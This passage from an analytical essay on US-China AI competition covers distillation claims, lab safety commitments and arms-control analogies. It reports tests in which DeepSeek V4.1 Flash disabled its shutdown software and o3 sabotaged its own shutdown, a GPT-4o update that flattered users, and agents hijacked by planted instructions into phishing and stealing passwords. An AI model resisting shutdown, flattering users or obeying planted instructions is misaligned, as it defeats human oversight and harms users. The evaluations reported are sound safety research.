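DeepSeek said in a 2025 *Nature* paper that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though its web data might contain some. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by the time the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called Anthropic's accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

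China's Commerce Ministry has given the fullest official answer. In July it denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and called distillation common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). In September it accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The complaint has some merit. Fortune (2026) noted alongside Anthropic's accusation that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement. The settlement weakens Anthropic's moral position more than its evidence about who used the accounts.

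Chinese documents make a blanket denial hard to believe. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found developers using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on the outputs of American models (Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026)). Individual cases are harder to settle. When the White House accused Moonshot over its Kimi K3 model in July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI was making the accusation itself by the end of September.

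Not every follower copies. In 2023 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

### How Chinese models perform in safety tests

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. When run as an agent, it was also 12 times as likely as leading American models to be hijacked, meaning diverted from its user's task by instructions that someone had planted.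 In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

The gap had become more uneven by the following summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model released in June with open weights, which anyone can download and run. CAISI compared its safeguards with those of GPT-5.5, three versions of Opus, and two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

| What CAISI tried | How GLM-5.2 responded |
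|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks | Refused most, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
| 10 long tasks in writing code to exploit software flaws | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones |
| Hijacking with 31 publicly known attacks | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with attacks tailored to the model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American ones |

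GLM-5.2 could recognise a request that sounded criminal, but it helped with the same kind of work when nobody stated a bad purpose. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes, found the same weakness in Kimi K3 in July. Nothing stopped K3 from attempting to attack software or a simulated company network, but it was less capable than the best American models. It completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven. In tests on 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their abilities, so this test compares the models' abilities, not their safeguards.

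Fangcun AI, a Chinese group whose core members come from Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published one of the few assessments from outside the US government. It ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026, without funding or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model behaved better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including one involving blackmail. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software 39 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when its instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. It often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so these figures may not describe its normal behaviour.

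Fangcun did not test an American model alongside it, but American models have done similar things. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite being told to allow it. The two tests are too different to be used to rank the models.

### What explains the gap

Copying is a plausible cause of weaker safety, but nobody has isolated its effect. If distillation removes safeguards, developers that rely on it more should have less safe models. Yet Anthropic accuses Z.ai of distilling Claude, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is better at refusing biology questions and resisting hijacking than other Chinese models. ByteDance would be a useful comparison, because its models should be just as unsafe as those of other Chinese developers if copying is not to blame, but none of these evaluations included a ByteDance model.

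Chinese developers may also spend less on safety, but they don't publish budgets that would show whether they do. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the companies had published their own safety results for only 31 of them, and for only nine by launch day. The companies may have tested privately, and at about 95 releases each, many of these models must be minor variants. But outsiders can't tell whether a developer that publishes nothing tested privately or skipped testing. The improvements in GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4.1 suggest that a follower can make its models safer with effort.

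Open release adds to the risk because anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals and run it without a monitor. CAISI therefore treats its results for open-weight models as a minimum estimate of how easy they are to misuse. This added risk comes from how a company distributes its model, whether or not it copied anything, so it also applies to American open-weight models such as gpt-oss.

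The evaluators' choices also matter. In the 2026 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models as customers get them, with outer filters on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no filters added, and did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own online services. The tests fairly show what each buyer receives, but they are a poor way to judge which developer trained its model more carefully. A better test would run every model both with and without equivalent filters. CAISI may also be suspected of bias, because it works for a government that calls these models "adversary AI", and the commerce secretary introduced its 2025 findings by saying that "American AI dominates". However, CAISI reported GLM-5.2's strengths plainly, and the gap of 94 to 8 per cent was very large.

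### The leaders' shorter tests

OpenAI gave its testers about six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported that in May 2024 the company squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week and invited staff to the launch party before the tests had finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers of o3 had less than a week. A person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

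OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. This is partly convincing, but automation mostly speeds up tests that someone has already thought of, and the GPT-4 tester was describing discoveries that took people time to make. Former staff also objected that the company sometimes tested an earlier version of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI said the two were practically identical.

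In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and even endorse their harmful ideas. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and went ahead because trial users liked the new version. It began withdrawing the update three days later. No public evidence links the mistake to a particular rival. OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because the model ran on its own computers, whereas Z.ai could not have recalled every downloaded copy of GLM-5.2.

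### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards against catastrophic misuse. The clause lets OpenAI relax these safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall danger. It also promised to announce any adjustment and to remain more protective than the other developer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, responded that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions.

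Under Google DeepMind's policy, adopting some protections may also depend on whether others do. This can be reasonable, because one company protects few people by refusing to provide a dangerous ability that is already freely available. But the companies judge this for themselves. One careless release could give a second company a reason to relax its protections, which could then give a third company a reason to do the same.

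Anthropic made the strongest promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause training if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety measures. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024, Anthropic had widened the exception to cover cases where any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

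On 24 February 2026, the day after its distillation announcement, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to keep such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. It also cited uncertain measurements of danger, slow progress on regulation, and security standards that no company could meet without government help. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it both led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It also promised to publish a plan for its safety work and regular reports on risk.

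Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, told Time that the change showed safety methods were not keeping up with the models. He welcomed the emphasis on transparency but feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. Another objection is that a promise to stop matters most when stopping is hard, which is when Anthropic concluded it could no longer keep its own. Anthropic's claim that stopping alone would not help also goes further than Gan's model supports, since one company's restraint still lowers the risk in that model.

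### Was China the rival that mattered?

The best evidence for a direct effect of Chinese competition dates from January 2025. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the new competitor and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". He did not say which tests, if any, this would shorten.

Most of the other evidence points to American rivals. OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o eight months before DeepSeek released R1, and one day before Google's annual developer conference. The people who told the Financial Times about the shorter o3 tests blamed competition, and the newspaper named Google, Meta and xAI as rivals. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI because of Google's progress. Kaplan's "competitors" could include Chinese companies, but his argument does not depend on them.

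The gaps between competitors fit this reading. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April, and GLM-5.2 matched an American model released six months earlier. Leading American companies are often only weeks or a few months apart. If the nearest competitor matters most, as in Armstrong's model with full information, OpenAI should worry more about Google's next release than DeepSeek's.

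China probably matters more through its effect on American politics. OpenAI cited DeepSeek in March 2025 when it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, and Anthropic gave the lack of regulation as one reason for abandoning its pause. If fear of China makes Washington reluctant to regulate all American companies at once, each company must decide alone whether to be careful and risk falling behind. This effect is hard to measure because the companies would have commercial reasons to resist regulation even if no Chinese developer were close behind.

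## Agreements meant to slow deployment or limit the damage

Rival governments could escape some of this pressure by agreeing to be careful together. The United States and the Soviet Union made several safety agreements while they were enemies, but these mostly covered what to do once something had gone wrong and left testing to each side. American and Chinese leaders have so far approached AI in much the same way.

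### Cold War measures between enemies

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode an important letter from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter line, the "hotline", which opened that August. They chose text over speech to give translators time and reduce misunderstandings. The best evidence that it helped comes from the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American carrier aircraft were heading towards the scene. Nobody can prove that Soviet commanders would have misread the flight without the message. The hotline agreement did not limit any weapons, so neither side had much to gain by cheating, though a leader could still lie over the line.

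In the September 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, each government promised to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons and to announce test launches of missiles that would fly beyond its borders towards the other country. Each also promised to report unexplained nuclear incidents and unidentified objects detected by its warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war. Satellites could detect unannounced launches, but nobody could check the reports of false alarms, and each side judged for itself which ones were serious enough to mention.

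That judgement left governments a lot of room to stay silent. When test data set off the false alarm at NORAD in November 1979, the story reached the newspapers, and Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain. The Soviet alarm of September 1983 stayed secret until the 1990s. Soviet officials could have argued that the alarm never created a risk of war, so it is unclear whether their silence broke the agreement. Either way, a government that kept quiet could hide a weakness in its warning system, and its rival would probably never find out.

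In 1998 the American and Russian presidents agreed to share warning data directly. Officers from both countries worked together at a temporary centre in Colorado around New Year 2000, when many people feared computers would mishandle the date. In June 2000 the two governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but disputes over taxes and legal liability delayed it, relations worsened, and it never opened. The centre would have been most useful for identifying launches by other countries. An officer in Petrov's position would have gained less, because he would have had to trust American data about whether America was attacking.

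The United States also tried to make Soviet weapons safer without an agreement. In the early 1960s it began fitting nuclear weapons in Europe with locks, called permissive action links, so that troops could not use them without a code from higher authority. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, described the locks in a public speech, hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. He revealed the idea but not the circuit design, which might have helped someone defeat the locks. The Soviet Union later developed its own controls, including the physical block on launching that Podvig describes. It might well have done so without the speech, because its leaders had their own strong reasons to keep officers from firing without permission.

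### Trading knowledge for restraint

McNaughton asked for nothing in return, but *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower gives up a dangerous line of research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

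In the model, two states decide in each period whether to spend 1 unit on research. Research may produce a useful discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. A discovery is worth α per period to a state that holds it alone, or α/2 to each if both have it. Any discovery may also be the breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner gains τ per period and the other state loses κ.

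Under the pact, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts researching, the pact ends and both race.

In one of the examples that Stafford and Trager plot, α is 0.9, τ is 1 and κ is 4, and each state that does research costs both sides an average of 0.25 per period in accidents. A leader that withholds a discovery keeps an extra 0.45 per period, but it then has to live with the follower's accidents and might lose the breakthrough. A follower that keeps the pact saves the cost of research and avoids the accidents it would have caused, but it gives up its chance of winning. The size of the gap decides which of these matters more:

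| Follower's distance behind | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| One discovery | Keeps the pact | Prefers to race, because it might win |
| Two discoveries | Keeps the pact | Keeps the pact |
| Three or more | Stops sharing, because the follower is little threat | Would keep the pact |

Lowering the stakes can make the pact fail. If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the follower would accept the pact however far behind it was, but the leader is no longer worried enough to share. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up the race, with or without a pact. If they are worth a great deal compared with the harm from accidents, the pact fails whatever the gap between the two. That last case is discouraging for AI, because companies and armed forces benefit from each improvement long before any final breakthrough.

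If the leader offers money instead of knowledge, the follower falls further behind every year until the leader has no reason to keep paying. A follower that foresees this may refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, though Stafford and Trager also find cases where only payments work.

This closeness is also the main objection to the pact, because what the follower learns can speed up the work it has promised to abandon. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained a right to civilian nuclear technology. But several studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek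 nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. One of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, which suggests that the trade can work, though American protection of allies also explains part of that record. Some historians doubt that the treaty was a trade, because the United States had not committed to helping members when it signed. Stafford and Trager reply that the superpowers' first draft did not promise to share civilian technology, and that the superpowers added the promise because other countries demanded it. Several of those countries were close enough to building a bomb that the superpowers had reason to bargain with them.

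The pact can sometimes survive without inspections. A follower might accept the leader's discoveries while researching in secret, but it could not openly use what it found, and an accident would reveal the research. Stafford and Trager find that the follower gains nothing by cheating this way when the breakthrough is probably far off or accidents would be very harmful. In other cases it does gain, and the leader will refuse to share if it expects cheating. If the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed timetable for sharing. The pact may then collapse through bad luck, because the follower can't tell a leader with nothing new to share from one that is cheating.

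The model leaves out spending on safety, so it covers testing only indirectly. Fewer untested designs go into use because only the leader does research, and Stafford and Trager assume that anything the leader has already tried is safe for the follower to use. That would not be true of Corvian software running on Tesmar's noisier radar. Corvia would have to share its log of misread targets along with the software, and Tesmar would still have to run its own trials. Distillation creates a different problem because a follower that can copy the leader's capabilities without permission has less reason to make concessions to get them.

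### American and Chinese steps since 2024

Washington and Beijing have not tried a trade of this kind. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had reportedly resisted all nuclear arms talks for months beforehand, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Neither country can see whether a human makes that decision in the other's command system. A country that broke the agreement might make retaliation more certain if its leaders were killed, the problem Perimeter addressed, but it would risk starting a war by mistake. The agreement also doesn't cover the computers that warn of an attack, so a president who launched weapons because of a false alarm would still be complying with it. In May 2026 the South China Morning Post reported calls for the two countries to build on the agreement.

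The United States and China took a broader step in September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, when they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology and the date of the next talks. President Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

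Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer.

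| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| September: next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| September: the channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| November: human control | Humans involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, and no autonomy for "major military actions" | AI should always remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions |
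| November: who said it | Both leaders agreed | Xi said it to Trump |

An official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that a simple drone is not super intelligence, though the difference between "SI" and "AI" may be only a matter of taste. Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. That standard would leave each side to judge its own failures, as in 1971. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

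The two armed forces also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The memorandum could matter more than the AI channel if two automated weapons fired on each other, because officers would have to deal with the clash before anyone knew whether software had caused it.

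American officials soon made clear that they wanted to concede little. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By 2 October he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). His position is more compatible with an emergency channel than with a pact that would require the leading country to share what it knows.

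Bessent said on 10 November that the American-Chinese dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Of all the steps the two countries have taken, this one deals most directly with testing. Good test methods could help Chinese developers find faults without teaching them how to build a stronger model. But a developer could train its model to pass the shared tests while it remained unsafe in other ways, and neither country has promised to delay a model that fails.

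It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the dialogue was still upcoming. Xinhua reported an agreement there to draw up a plan for the wider relationship but mentioned no session on AI. Xi said the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" on AI risks, which reads more like a plan for future talks than a report of talks just held. By early December, neither government had clearly confirmed a session.

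The Shenzhen understanding is also looser than it sounds. A rule requiring human involvement in every military decision would cover a drone choosing a truck as its target, but a ban on autonomy in "major military actions" might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has defined "major" or explained how the understanding will work. Human involvement does not guarantee safety either, as the strike on the Minab school showed.

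### The companies' accord and the United Nations talks

At about the time he ruled out working with China, Trump announced a voluntary accord on AI signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies. If the companies keep it, the accord could do more for testing than a deal with Beijing, since most of the evidence on shortened tests points to competition among American companies. But a company that breaks a voluntary promise may release its model weeks before its rivals and risk little except its reputation. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't easily tell how long the company tested it before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have already loosened safety promises of their own, citing what competitors might do.

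States have discussed autonomous weapons at United Nations talks in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. One makes humans responsible for decisions to use these weapons, and another calls for risk assessment during design, testing and deployment. The principles are not binding, and nobody checks whether armed forces follow them.

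The Geneva group works by consensus, so any country can block a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among the three against. The group's task was to draft elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. Its last session before the conference was scheduled for 31 August to 4 September. Even if the draft became a treaty, it would bind only the countries that ratified it.

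Definitions have been as much of an obstacle as the consensus rule. In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing that exists, and China could support it without giving up any weapon it is known to have. For example, the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia apparently could not receive an order to stop, but nobody has reported that it could evolve.

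### What an inspector could check

Governments can count a rival's missile silos in satellite images, but the images don't show whether a drone's software waits for approval before it attacks, and an engineer may be able to change that software in minutes. Hardware gives some clues. A drone with no antenna cannot receive a last-minute order, and inspectors could examine a switch that physically blocks a launch. But few governments would let a rival study their nuclear controls that closely, because the rival might learn how to disable them.

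Investigators can learn more after an attack. In Zaporizhzhia they examined the drone's computer and stored code. States could make such inquiries easier by keeping detailed logs and depositing a digital fingerprint of each day's records with a neutral body. If they later had to produce the records, anyone could use the fingerprint to check whether they had been altered. The fingerprint would not show whether the records were accurate to begin with, and a state with something to hide could refuse to produce them.

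Governments could also let foreign observers watch their tests. An observer could count trials and note which conditions the testers left out, but would also learn what makes the weapon fail. Sharing only the test methods, as Bessent proposed, avoids this problem, but then neither side can tell whether the other has run the tests. American evaluators have better access to their rival's commercial models, since they can download many of the best Chinese models and test them directly, while Chinese evaluators can usually reach the leading American models only through their makers' services.

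Agreements differ in how easily inspectors could detect a violation, and even more in how much a violator would gain. On the Ukrainian front, a drone that finishes its attack without a pilot can get through jamming that would stop an ordinary one, so an army that secretly broke a ban on such drones would benefit the same day. A government that let a computer make nuclear launch decisions would save a few minutes at the risk of destroying itself over a false alarm. The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is therefore more likely to last than an uninspected ban on self-guiding drones, even though neither side can verify it.
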